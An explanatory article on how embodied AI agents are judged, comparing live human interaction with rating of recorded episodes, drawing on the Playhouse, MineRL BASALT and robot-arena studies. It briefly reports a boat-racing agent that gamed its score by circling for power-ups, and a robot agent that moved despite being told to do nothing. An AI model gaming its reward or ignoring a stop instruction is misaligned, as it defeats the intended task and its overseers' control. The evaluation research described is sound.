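# Judging embodied agents by live human interaction or by rating recorded episodes

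## What are the two protocols, and why must people judge at all?

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts through a body, which may be a robot or an avatar in a simulated world. Researchers build such agents to carry out ordinary requests, such as fetching a book or saying what is on a shelf. To find out how good an agent is at this, somebody or something has to decide, one episode at a time, whether it did what the person asked. (An episode is a single run of the agent from start to stop, usually a few minutes long.)

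A computer can check whether some goals have been met. A chess program can check for mate, and many video games keep score. But if the goal is "Put the cup near me", most people could tell at once whether the result will do, though none of them could write out in advance everything that would count. A fuzzy goal is one that people can recognise as met or unmet but nobody can fully specify as a program. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023), by the organisers of a contest for agents in the building game Minecraft, uses "fuzzy" in nearly this sense. The contest's tasks have no easy-to-define reward function, meaning a formula that scores what the agent does.

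When the goal is fuzzy, people have to judge, and they can do it during the episode or afterwards.

In a live evaluation, a person instructs the agent and reacts to it in real time. For example, a person might type "put the cup near me", see the agent pick up the wrong cup, and type "no, the blue one". Once the agent has responded, the person records whether it succeeded or failed.

In recorded-episode rating, people watch recordings of the agent and judge its behaviour. For example, a rater might read the instruction, skip to the last few seconds of the video, see where the cup ended up and click "success". The rater can rewind the video but cannot say anything to the agent.

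### Writing a test for the cup

Both protocols use up people's time, so it is worth seeing how far a program could get. The simplest test reads two positions from the simulator when the episode ends and returns a success if

distance(cup, speaker) < *d*

for some threshold *d* that the programmer picks. Half a metre might suit a person at a desk. It would fail an agent that sensibly left the cup on a side table sixty centimetres from an armchair, and it would pass one that left the cup on the floor behind the chair.

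A smaller distance also doesn't always mean a better result. *Building interactive agents in video game worlds*, a 2022 post from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, gives the example "Put the ball close to the box". A formula that rewards closeness would give its top score to a ball inside the box, but the speaker probably wants the ball next to it.

Then there is the question of which cup. If the room holds three, the test needs to know whether the speaker meant the one she had just been drinking from or would accept any of them. And the formula contains only positions, so an agent that empties the cup over the carpet on the way still passes. The programmer can add a term for spilled liquid, then another for cups left upside down, then another for cups balanced on the edge of a table. Each patch deals with a failure that somebody has already thought of. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team,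 which uses a cup example of its own in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), adds that the test must cope with every way of phrasing the request while ignoring irrelevant details such as the cup's colour. (Colour is irrelevant, of course, only until somebody asks for the blue cup.)

The gaps matter more when an agent is trained to maximise the formula, because training then rewards behaviour that exploits them. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned a boat-racing game from its score. The agent circled endlessly, collecting power-ups for bonus points, and never finished the race.

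### The Playhouse

DeepMind's researchers wrote programmed tests for household requests in a simulated house. Much of the evidence on how people judge embodied agents comes from the same house. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) presented the first version, the Playroom. A generator lays out a new L-shaped space for every episode and fills it with toys, furniture, shelves and containers. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) presented the Playhouse, which has several adjoining rooms (a living room, a pantry, a bathroom). Episodes grew from a maximum of two minutes to five.

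Two avatars, a setter and a solver, share the house. The setter gives an instruction or asks a question, and the solver carries it out or answers. Both can walk around, pick things up and send each other typed messages. A person or an agent can fill either role, but in a live evaluation a person plays the setter and the agent plays the solver.

A typical prompt for the setter is "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects". The setter then wanders round to see what the room contains and makes up a request. Some setters get no prompt and choose freely. This produces a lot of variety, with setters typing 320,144 different utterances across the 610,608 Playroom episodes that pairs of people recorded.

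It also produces the same kind of ambiguity as the cup test. In one episode, a setter who had been prompted to have something lifted looked at a red toy aeroplane and typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver walked to the table, found a blue keyboard beside it and lifted that. The researchers count this as a success, which seems right. A program that had stored the aeroplane as the target would have marked the episode as a failure.

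Google DeepMind still used the Playhouse as a research environment in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), a paper on agents that follow instructions in many games. In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), the team acknowledged that it had not given other researchers access to the environment, the data or the rating tools, so nobody elsewhere could simply rerun its comparisons.

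### How programmed tests fared there

The team wrote six scripted probe tasks. In three, the solver gets a fixed instruction (go to something, lift it, or put it near something else). In the other three, it gets a fixed question (what colour something is, how many there are, or whether there is one). The game engine then checks the result.

People also took these tests, without being told how they had done, and their scores in 2020 were good but not perfect. Some may have made mistakes. But the researchers also noticed that people's sense of having finished a task did not always match the programmed definition, so the test is partly at fault when competent adults fail a task as simple as putting one toy near another.

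The 2021 paper on the Playhouse is more specific about what goes wrong. An agent that answers "sky blue" or "cyan" where the script expects "blue" gets no credit. A lifting test needs a minimum height, and a height that makes sense for a toy duck makes little sense for a table. For counting, a correction to the scoring rule after the fact moved the measured score by up to 30%, though the agent was the same before and after. (The team mentions that figure without showing the data.)

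Programmed tests still have some use. In 2020 they ranked the agents in roughly the same order as human raters did. In 2022, with a larger set of agents, the rank correlation between programmed test scores and people's live judgments was 0.64, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that the correlation is weakest once agents pass a certain level of competence. Programmed tests can therefore separate a very poor agent from a middling one, but they become unreliable around the point where agents are good enough to be worth comparing carefully.

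The team also trained agents on the scripted rewards. These agents did well on the six scripted tests but poorly on requests that people had made up. The team guesses that they could not generalise to the variety of human requests. Six narrow tasks may be poor training under any scoring rule, and this experiment does not separate the effect of having so few tasks from the effect of scoring them by script. Still, covering more tasks with scripts would require writing a success test for each new kind of request, which was the original difficulty.

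Another automatic score measures how well an agent that learns by imitation predicts what a person would do next. It gives every action equal weight, so a moment of standing still counts as much as the grasp on which the whole task depends. In the 2020 experiments, the agents that human raters liked best were worse at this prediction than the simpler agents they outperformed.

People are also imperfect judges. Two raters can watch the same video and disagree about whether the ball is "near" the box, so a human verdict on a fuzzy goal is never as final as checkmate. But "near" means only what speakers and listeners will accept, so a disagreement between raters is at least evidence about the request, whereas a programmer's threshold is one person's guess, fixed before anyone has made a request. A model can learn to imitate human verdicts, as DeepMind's have, but people have to supply the verdicts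 first.

### "Live or recorded" is two choices

The two protocols look like the two ends of a single choice. In practice a researcher chooses twice.

One choice is whether the human partner in the episode is live, replayed, or absent. In setter replay, researchers re-run a person's recorded actions while a new agent acts freely in the same scene. Without a partner, the agent works on a task alone.

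The other choice is between a participant judge, who took part in the episode, and an observer judge, who only watched it, as it happened or on a recording.

The two protocols are easy to confuse, partly because DeepMind has changed what it means by "interactive" evaluation. In 2020, the team used the term for an evaluation in which people played the setter live, walking around the Playroom and giving the agent instructions. But the success rates came from human raters, apparently a separate group, who reviewed the recordings offline and marked the agent's side of each episode. They used the same interface to rate episodes in which no live person had appeared. By December 2021, the setters themselves reported whether the interaction had succeeded. Both of the team's 2022 papers on the Playhouse also use "interactive evaluation" to mean judgment by the person who interacted with the agent.

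An "interactive" score from 2020 and one from 2022 therefore come from different kinds of judge, as well as different agents and different versions of the house.

The table sets out the combinations, with one study for each that researchers have used.

| Human partner in the episode | Participant judge | Observer judge |
|---|---|---|
| Live | *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, "interactive" evaluation |
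| Replayed | none possible | *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, "observational" evaluation |
| Absent | none possible | Shah and colleagues |

Two cells are empty by definition, because nobody can judge an episode as a participant if nobody took part in it. This includes replays, since the person whose actions the researchers re-run took part only in the original episode.

The bottom row describes a contest that Shah and colleagues ran in Minecraft, which is unrelated to the Playhouse. Agents worked alone on tasks such as building a scenic waterfall. A contractor then watched videos of two agents doing the same task and picked the agent that had done it better.

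DeepMind's Standardised Test Suite, from 2022, falls between the lower two rows. It replays the setter's actions from a recorded interaction until the agent takes control. The setter's avatar then does nothing while the agent continues, and people rate what the agent does from that point.

The combination of a live partner and an observer judge is hard to classify because it meets the definitions of both protocols. It is also the most informative combination for explaining why live and recorded scores differ. Replacing the observer's verdict with the setter's changes only the judge, while replacing the live setter with a replay changes only the partner. Comparing those two variants directly changes both, so a gap between their scores could come from either.

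### What to compare them on

Realism, effort and repeatability matter in choosing between the protocols. Realism is how closely the episode resembles what the agent would meet in use, with a person who has their own wishes and changes their mind. Effort is mainly human time. A live setter has to sit through every minute, while a rater can skip ahead. Repeatability is whether repeating an evaluation would give the same result, which is hard to guarantee when each live setter invents new requests.

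The last standard is which failures a protocol can reveal. In the cup example, suppose the original solver, a person, picked up the right cup, so the setter had no reason to say anything further. Researchers then replay the setter's recording with a new agent, which picks up the wrong cup. The replayed setter stays silent. A rater can see the mistake and mark it, but nobody learns whether the agent would have put the cup down on hearing "no, the blue one", or stopped if told to stop. A correction is anything a person says or does during an episode to change what the agent is doing. It responds to a particular mistake, and the setter's recording ended before the new agent made its mistake.

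## How is a live evaluation run, and what distorts it?

A live setter can object to a mistake as soon as the agent makes it. This is the main appeal of live evaluation, but it also causes many of its problems, because a person who reacts to the agent will not treat every agent alike.

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team used the same basic procedure in both of its 2022 Playhouse papers. In each five-minute episode, a human setter types an instruction or question, watches what the agent does, marks the attempt as a success or failure, and then asks for something else. Setters average 3.5 instructions per episode. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports about 2,200 episodes per agent, or roughly 7,700 instructions and over 180 hours of setters' time. The agent's score is the percentage of attempts marked as successes.

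Even a distortion of a few points matters when a good agent scores only a few points below people. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that its agent trained on human feedback scored 89%. The paper gives this as 93% of the human solvers' rate in one place and 92% in another, so people must have failed at about one request in twenty-five.

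Setters either give free-form instructions or improvise on a prompt such as "Ask the other player to hand you something." Prompts let researchers make sure that every agent faces some counting questions and some lifting tasks, which matters if setters would otherwise keep returning to a few favourites. But requests that fit the same prompt can differ in difficulty, as "hand me the ball" and "hand me the smaller of the two books behind the sofa" do.

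### The case for letting people choose

DeepMind's team wanted agents that could cooperate with people who make up their own requests. A live evaluation tests agents in that situation, so researchers don't have to decide in advance which requests matter or guess how people will phrase them. For example, a setter might notice a bathtub and ask the agent to put something in it.

The setter can also respond to what the agent does. If the agent asks "which cup?", the setter can answer, and if it holds out the cup, the setter can take it. If it heads for the wrong room, the setter can call it back at once or wait to see whether it recovers. The setter also decides when the agent has finished, and the team used those decisions to measure how long each task took. For these reasons, the team treats live evaluation as the standard that cheaper methods should match.

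The sample still differs from real use. The people setting the tasks are research participants in a toy house, and they don't need the results, such as a tissue roll placed in the bath. They may give up sooner than someone who wanted the task done, or be more forgiving because the outcome doesn't matter to them.

The headline score also leaves out part of what a live episode can reveal. Suppose one agent brings the blue cup straight away and another brings it after two corrections. A setter may well mark both as successes, even though only the second has had occasion to show that it responds to corrections. To measure how well agents take correction, somebody would have to count the corrections and record what followed each one.

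### Easier requests for weaker agents

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that setters tend to give somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents. This is probably because a setter who has just watched an agent fail at something basic, such as walking around a table, is unlikely to ask it to do something harder, such as arranging fruit by colour.

When setters give a weak agent easier requests, its score rises and the gap between it and a better agent narrows. The team gives no figure in describing this effect, so here is an invented example. Agent A succeeds at 90% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones, while Agent B succeeds at 80% and 30%. Each agent gets 100 requests. Setters split A's requests evenly between easy and hard, but they notice that B is struggling and make 70 of its requests easy.

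| | Easy requests | Hard requests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, equal mix | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 75% |
| Agent B, equal mix | 40 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 55% |
| Agent B, easier mix | 56 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 65% |

On equal terms, A leads by 20 points. The easier mix hides half of that lead, although neither agent has changed. The number of points hidden is

(increase in the share of easy requests) × (B's easy success rate − B's hard success rate)

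or 0.2 × 50 = 10. The distortion is therefore worst for an agent that does well on simple requests and collapses on difficult ones. If setters had given B 90 easy requests, the two agents would have tied at 75%. If they had given it nothing else, B would have come out ahead with 80%.

Some of this adjustment is realistic. A person who lived with agent B would also learn to ask it for less, and 65% might be a good forecast of how often she got what she asked for. But the score doesn't reflect the drop in what she asks for, so comparing the agents' capabilities requires the 20-point figure.

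Telling setters to be demanding would not solve the problem. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes one set of episodes in which people were asked to give the agent requests they expected it to struggle with. This should stop setters from going easy on the agent, but a request that troubles a weak agent is usually easier than one that troubles a strong agent, so the difficulty would still rise with the agent's ability.

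### Judges who differ, and judges who change

Live setters disagree about what counts as "near", just as raters of videos do. The team found that scores varied between participants and between sessions with the same participant.

How much a setter's strictness distorts a comparison between agents depends on how the episodes are divided among setters. Suppose one setter passes ten percentage points fewer attempts than her colleagues. If she runs all of agent A's episodes and none of agent B's, A's score is ten points lower than it would have been with her colleagues. If she runs half the episodes for each agent, both scores fall by five points and the gap between them stays the same. Changes in strictness over time can distort the comparison in the same way. If setters are more lenient in March than in June, an agent they test in March has an advantage over one they test in June.

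The team warns that people's behaviour shifts over time, partly in response to how well agents perform, but doesn't say in which direction. Later agents' scores could rise if setters learn which phrasings agents understand, or fall if setters get used to competent agents and stop forgiving mistakes. It is therefore risky to compare this month's score with one from last year. It would be safer to keep an old agent in the pool and retest it alongside each new one. Since the old agent hasn't changed, any change in its score must come from the people or the procedure.

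### Agents too slow to test

An agent in the Playhouse has to act 30 times a second to keep up with a live partner, which leaves about 33 milliseconds for each action. The best agent in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, a large model called MIA\*\*, was too slow, so the team could not test it live. They could still collect ratings of its recorded behaviour, because a simulator can pause while a slow agent computes its next move.

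A live ranking can therefore leave out the best agent. The team found that larger agents performed better, but larger agents also run more slowly on the same hardware, so they are more likely to be excluded. A researcher who looked only at live scores might conclude that increasing an agent's size no longer helped, when the larger agents had been too slow to qualify for the test.

A live evaluation meant to predict usefulness should count speed, because a person cannot do much with an agent that freezes between steps. But engineers can often speed up a good model later, as DeepMind's team intended to do, so it seems better to report speed separately than to let it decide which agents get a score.

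### Which remedies work on which distortion

Blinding means hiding from the setter which agent is playing. It addresses bias from loyalty and expectation, such as when a setter knows she is testing the new model and hopes it will do well. It does little to stop setters from making easier requests of a struggling agent, because they can see it struggling without knowing its name, perhaps after half a minute of watching.

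If researchers assign setters and dates to agents at random, strict judges and lenient weeks should affect all agents about equally. Differences between people then add noise to the scores without favouring any agent. But setters will still go easier on the weaker agent whenever they meet it.

Researchers can prevent this by giving every setter the same requests, word for word, or by having setters write their requests before they see the agent move. Both methods remove some of the freedom that made the protocol worth running, and they control only the opening request, because anything the setter says afterwards depends on what the agent did.

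Researchers could check this with less work by scoring the first request of each episode separately, since a setter who meets an unnamed agent for the first time cannot yet have adjusted to it. If A's lead over B is wider on first requests than on later ones, easing by the setters is a likely cause, though the mess left over from earlier requests might also contribute.

The same person can also test both agents, ideally making the same request in the same room, with half the setters testing B first. A strict setter is then strict with both. DeepMind's team considered a similar method for collecting preferences but decided against it. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the team argues that long interactions diverge even from identical starting conditions, until they are too different to compare fairly. The team expected particular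 difficulty in robotics, where nobody can reset the world with a keystroke. Robotics researchers have since made such comparisons by using short tasks and putting the objects back by hand.

### Live trials on physical robots

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, compared seven agents (called "policies" in robotics papers) that control the same type of robot arm, using evaluators at seven universities. When an evaluator requests a pair of agents, a central server picks two at random and supplies only their network addresses. The evaluator arranges a scene, perhaps after wheeling the robot somewhere new, and writes an instruction. Agent A runs until it finishes or runs out of time, the evaluator restores the scene as closely as possible, and agent B attempts the same task. Afterwards, the evaluator gives each agent a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses a favourite and explains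 the choice in writing.

This design combines most of the remedies. The evaluator chooses the task before either robot moves and gives both agents the same one, so they can't give the weaker one an easier task. The same person judges both within a few minutes. Evaluators can still tailor tasks to what robots in general can do, and Atreya and colleagues consider it a strength that tasks can change as agents improve. This flexibility helps in ranking current agents against each other, but it makes average progress scores from different years unsuitable for comparison.

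The blinding may be imperfect. One family of agents in the pool was often idle, so a regular evaluator might learn to recognise it. The evaluator has also seen how A performed before resetting the objects for B.

The team collected 612 paired comparisons. After each one, evaluators also ran the other five agents on the same task, for a total of 4,284 episodes. Ranking the agents by their average progress scores across all episodes gave a reference ranking. The paired comparisons reproduced this ranking better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, but they had an advantage because the reference ranking came from the same tasks, scenes and evaluators. The result is good evidence that testing two agents per task can stand in for testing all seven, but weaker evidence that the evaluators chose the right tasks.

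In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator's preference did not match the progress scores. In one comparison, both agents closed a drawer most of the way, but one went straight to it while the other wandered towards some plastic food first. In another, both took an object out of a bowl, and the evaluator preferred the agent that put it down on the table beside the bowl, as a person would. A success-or-failure score would not capture either difference.

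### Ranking agents when every task is different

Evaluators who choose their own tasks will choose some that are far too hard or too easy. The standard way to turn paired preferences into a ranking, the Bradley–Terry model, ignores this. It gives each agent an ability θ and sets

P(evaluator prefers A to B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference in ability matters, whatever the task.

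Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, use a model with a difficulty β for each task:

P(agent succeeds at task) = σ(θ − β)

Two agents with abilities 1 and 0 succeed 73% and 50% of the time on a task of difficulty 0, a gap of 23 points. On a task of difficulty 4, they succeed about 5% and 2% of the time, a gap of only about 3 points. Giving both agents the same task is therefore fair, but it may not show which agent is better. If both fail, the model raises its estimate of the task's difficulty, and if both succeed, it lowers it. Atreya and colleagues had also added difficulty to their ranking model, along with a term for agents that are unusually good or bad at certain groups of tasks. Their version infers the groups from the preferences alone, and it matched their reference ranking better than plain Bradley–Terry did.

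RoboColosseum is a larger successor to RoboArena. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, evaluators made 5,699 blinded comparisons at 124 sites, including offices, libraries, food courts and factories. The organisers hired up to 30 full-time operators. They tested five agents built for robot control and three general-purpose AI models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) on several kinds of robot. As in RoboArena, evaluators invented the tasks, but they also rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10.

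The success rate was 30.7% on tasks rated 1 to 4 for difficulty and 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10. This drop of about 30 points matches agent A's in the invented example above and suggests how much a person's choice of request can change a score. However, the ratings may be biased, because evaluators record them along with their verdicts, and someone who has just watched two robots fail may decide that the task was harder than it looked. The ranking model uses the ratings only as a starting estimate, which it revises based on the results.

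The rankings also depended on the choice of sites. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites into two halves and ranked the agents separately in each. On two of the robots, the halves ranked about 85% of agent pairs in the same order. On the cheapest robot the figure was only 59%, when guessing would give 50%. The halves differ in their tasks and rooms as well as their evaluators, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the evaluators. Blinding the operators was also a sensible precaution because several of the researchers had built MolmoAct2, which had the highest estimated score among the five specialised agents in all six categories of task.

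The general-purpose models would have failed DeepMind's speed requirement by a wide margin. Each move requires a call over the internet, and the system discards a call only after 120 seconds. The organisers limited the number of moves and control steps and let the robot wait between them. This works for a bowl on a table, which stays where it is for two minutes, but probably wouldn't work for a person holding out a hand for the bowl. Long pauses may also weaken the blinding, since an evaluator can presumably tell a robot that stops to wait for a server from one that moves continuously. In 901 comparisons between the two kinds of agent, the general-purpose model made more progress in 394, the specialised agent made more in 265, and 242 were tied.

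### May the evaluator step in?

In both robot trials, a person gives an instruction and watches the result live. In RoboArena, though, the evaluator's part in the episode ends with the instruction. Atreya and colleagues describe no corrections during a task. They mention intervention only for the safety check on new agents, when a trained evaluator stands ready to step in quickly.

The closest thing to a stop command in the RoboArena results is an instruction to "do absolutely nothing". The strongest agent in the pool moved anyway, according to a summary that a language model compiled from the evaluators' notes. But the evaluator gave that instruction before the episode began, so it tests whether the agent understands a negative instruction and doesn't show whether the agent would stop halfway through a movement.

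RoboColosseum's evaluators may end a run that could damage the robot or the objects around it, and the run then counts as a failure. In a separate part of the project with fixed tasks, they stopped testing one agent for this reason on a drawer task after one of 25 trials, and another on a microwave task after nine. A stopped run shows that a person had to step in, but not whether the agent would have obeyed an instruction to stop, because the evaluator ends the run without waiting for the agent to respond.

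The software for live correction already exists, and the standing instructions tell the three general-purpose models to treat any feedback the operator gives during a run as trusted guidance. Nguyen and colleagues report no trials that used live correction. It would also complicate a paired comparison, because A and B will make different mistakes and need different corrections, so after the first correction they would no longer be tested under the same conditions.

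## How are recordings of an agent working alone rated?

When an agent works alone, no human partner can make the task easier or correct the agent partway through. Researchers lose the partner's reactions, but they can give every agent the same task from the same starting point, and a judge can watch two attempts side by side.

Judges can label each recorded attempt a success or a failure, as raters did for SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent that plays video games. They can also watch two attempts and pick the better one, as judges did in the Minecraft contest MineRL BASALT.

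### Four tasks in Minecraft

*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) proposed the contest and its four tasks. Teams submit a trained agent for each task. The table gives an abridged version of the 2022 wording.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | Look around for a natural cave and end the episode inside it, without digging down from the surface | 3 minutes |
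| Make a waterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall in the mountains, then take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes |
| Build an animal pen | Fence in at least two animals of one kind beside a village house, with a gate, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
| Build a village house | Build a house in the style of the village, without harming the village, then give a short tour | 12 minutes |

A program could count the animals in a pen. It would have more trouble with "beautiful", "scenic" and "in the style of the village".

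The last task probably includes a tour to help the judges. The video shows only what the agent sees, so the agent has to turn round slowly until all the walls and the roof have been in view. Otherwise, judges would find it hard to give credit for a good house.

The agent must also decide when it has finished. Minecraft has no camera, so in 2021 throwing a snowball counted as taking the picture. In 2022 the agent pressed the Escape key instead, which ended the episode, and the last frame served as the picture. An agent that built a good waterfall but wandered off without taking the picture had no photograph of it.

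### Two videos from the same world

Minecraft generates each world from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same landscape and starting place. The two videos in a comparison always come from the same seed, and *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) lists eleven test seeds for each task. BEDD is the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset, which contains the judges' answers from the 2022 contest and recordings of people doing the tasks.

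Matching seeds matters because the starting place can decide the outcome. In the human recordings, one player found a cave and ended the episode in under three seconds, and another fell into a ravine and died in under five. Without matched seeds, a poor agent that started beside a cave could beat a good one that started far from one. Matching controls only the start. After a minute of walking, the two agents may see different terrain, but mostly because they chose different directions.

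A judge in 2022 opened a web page, which picked one of the four tasks at random and showed the task description above two videos, labelled "left player" and "right player". The page also offered example videos with notes on what made them good. For the waterfall, the judge then

1. ticked whether each player had created a waterfall, and whether each had ended the video looking at one it had made;
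2. compared the players on efficiency of movement, choice of location, quality of the picture and human-likeness;
3. chose the left player, the right player or a draw overall;
4. wrote at least 100 characters to justify the choice.

The other forms followed the same pattern with different questions. The animal pen form had six factual questions, including whether the pen had a gate and whether it stood next to a house.

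The organisers told judges that the detailed questions might help them decide who did better. The questions therefore partly determine what "better" means, because a judge who has just compared two locations will probably give location some weight. Shah and colleagues don't regard biased judges as a major problem for a contest, since teams are supposed to aim for what the judges prefer. They add that in real applications someone would have to check that the judges' preferences match what is actually valuable.

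### From hired contractors to crowd workers

In 2021 the organisers used a small pool of contractors, who called 80% of comparisons a draw. In 2022 they recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs. To qualify, workers needed at least 10,000 completed jobs, an acceptance rate of at least 99%, and a score of at least 65% on a Minecraft quiz, which included questions such as which creatures can hurt a player.

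The organisers read the written justifications to check that workers had made an effort, and threw out 417 answers, about one in eight, for faults such as duplicated or irrelevant text. This left 3,049 comparisons by 65 workers, at a cost of just under $15,000. The most active worker supplied about a tenth of the answers, so no single person's taste could dominate the result.

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, the organisers' account of the 2022 contest, recommends this method for future competitions. The method should catch a worker who pastes the same sentence into every form, but is less likely to catch one who skims the videos and writes something plausible. That has become easier now that a language model can write the 100 characters.

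Draws fell to between 28% and 44%, depending on the task. The crowd workers may have been more willing to choose a winner, but the agents had also changed. The 2022 teams started from a pretrained model that could already walk around and explore, which gave judges more differences to notice. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* allows for both explanations. Showing the 2021 videos to the 2022 workers would have helped to separate them.

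### How TrueSkill turns choices into ratings

The 17 agents form 136 possible pairs for each task, and judges cannot compare every pair often enough to establish directly which agent is better. The organisers used TrueSkill, a rating system common in Microsoft's online games. It gives each agent an estimated skill μ and an uncertainty σ, and updates both after every comparison.

Suppose a new agent A has μ = 25 and σ = 8, while B, which judges have seen many times, has μ = 30 and σ = 2. (The numbers are invented.) TrueSkill also uses β, here set to 4, for how much an agent's performance varies between attempts.

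The first step is to combine all the sources of uncertainty about who will do better:

c = √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²) = √(32 + 64 + 4) = 10

Next comes the expected result. The gap in skill, measured in units of c, is

t = (μ_A − μ_B) / c = (25 − 30) / 10 = −0.5

and the probability that A wins is Φ(t), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. This is 31%, so B is the favourite.

The judge picks A. TrueSkill measures the surprise by dividing the height of the bell curve at t by that probability:

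v = φ(t) / Φ(t) = 0.352 / 0.309 = 1.14

Each agent's skill then changes by v × σ² / c. Agent A gains 1.14 × 64 / 10 = 7.3 points and rises to 32.3. Agent B loses 1.14 × 4 / 10 = 0.5 points and falls to 29.5. A's skill changes sixteen times as much because its variance, σ², is sixteen times as large.

Finally, both uncertainties shrink. Each σ² is multiplied by 1 − wσ²/c², where w = v(v + t) = 0.73. A's σ falls from 8 to 5.8, and B's from 2 to 1.97.

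A now has the higher rating, but on these figures there is still about a one-in-three chance that B is the better agent. If B had won, as expected, A would have lost only 3.3 points.

This example leaves out draws. The full system counts two performances as a draw if they are within a set margin of each other, and a draw moves the two ratings closer together. A draw against a well-tested agent helps to rate a new one, though the organisers describe draws as uninformative, which is true if the aim is to separate two agents.

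The organisers also used the uncertainties to choose which videos to show next, picking the pairs that would reduce uncertainty the most. Milani and colleagues give this as one reason for preferring TrueSkill to Elo, the rating system used in chess, which doesn't track the uncertainty of its ratings.

### The 2022 results

To combine the tasks, the organisers took each agent's μ, subtracted the average for the task and divided by the standard deviation, or by 1 if the standard deviation was below 1. A score of 0 therefore means average for the pool. The pool contained the top 13 teams, a baseline agent trained to imitate human recordings, an agent that acted at random, and two human experts who co-wrote *BEDD*.

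| | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (3rd) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Imitation baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
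| Agent acting at random | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

No team came close to the human experts on any task. GoUp used image-recognition models to find its target, such as a cave or an animal, and handwritten scripts for much of the rest, including building the walls and doors of its house. UniTeam searched the human recordings for the moment most like the current one and copied what the person had done.

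The contest was meant to encourage agents that learn from human feedback, but a team that relied heavily on scripts won it. Judges couldn't take this into account because a video doesn't show whether behaviour was scripted or learned. The organisers had anticipated this problem and gave separate prizes for interesting research.

The answers to the detailed questions are more informative about GoUp than its rank. It created waterfalls at a rate fairly close to the human experts', but did much worse on location and on the picture. In the cave task, it was reasonably good at reaching places where a cave was likely, but struggled to find one. Milani and colleagues suspect its cave detector was at fault, which gives the team something specific to fix.

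No submitted agent outscored the human players on human-likeness or on any other question. The form asked only which player "seemed more human-like (rather than a bot or computer player)". Milani and colleagues point out that this doesn't specify a novice or an expert. A rater might therefore judge a clumsy human beginner less human-like than a program that plays smoothly.

They also suggest using the random agent to check the judges. It should score badly on everything except harm to the village, since an agent that achieves nothing is unlikely to do much damage. If it scored well on choice of location, the judges' answers would be suspect.

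The written justifications were less useful for ranking. Milani and colleagues ran them through software that classifies text as positive, neutral or negative. Comments were positive in 65% of comparisons involving the imitation baseline and 63% of those involving the random agent, though the two agents' TrueSkill scores differ by a full point. Each comment covers two players, so the praise may be for the other one.

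### The benchmark since then

*BEDD* lets other researchers reuse the contest at any time. They can record a new agent on the same seeds, show judges those videos next to the old ones, and add the answers to the existing comparisons. Milani and colleagues recommend TrueSkill for this and insist on human judges for the final evaluation.

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) does not follow this advice. It tests agents on the eleven seeds for the cave and waterfall tasks but replaces the judges' comparisons with fixed criteria, "for fairness". An agent passes the waterfall task if it places a bucket of water and the waterfall is in view in the last frame, and it passes the cave task if it enters a cave or a ravine. These criteria are easier to apply consistently, but they drop the words "beautiful" and "scenic", which had made the waterfall task fuzzy, so a mere trickle would count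 as much as an expert's best waterfall.

In *MineExplorer* (2026), a separate Minecraft benchmark, rules assign the scores, and people rate recordings mainly to test those rules. Annotators watch videos of Claude Opus 4.6 playing and judge whether it completed each step of a task. They also rate whether the scene was suitable for the task.

### Success labels for SIMA 2

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) tested an agent in commercial games and research environments, including the Playhouse. The agent is built on Google's Gemini model and, like a human player, sees the screen and controls the keyboard and mouse.

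The team used automatic tests where it could write them. In research environments, a program read the positions of objects. Commercial games rarely expose such information, so there the programs checked for text on the screen, such as a message confirming an event. If neither method suited a task, human raters watched the video and marked it as a success or failure.

Since raters don't always agree, the team collected five independent ratings for each video. If each rater were right 80% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority of five would be right 94% of the time. Extra raters help less when the instruction is ambiguous, because all five may read it in a way its writer did not intend.

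The team made the automatic tests stricter than those for SIMA 1, the agent's predecessor. One problem was that an agent could trigger the right message by accident and carry on. For some tasks, the message now has to stay on the screen for several seconds, which favours an agent that pauses when it thinks it has finished. Other tasks limit how many actions the agent may take after completing them. The team also added many more sequences of instructions, in which the agent receives each instruction after completing the previous one and must complete them all to pass.

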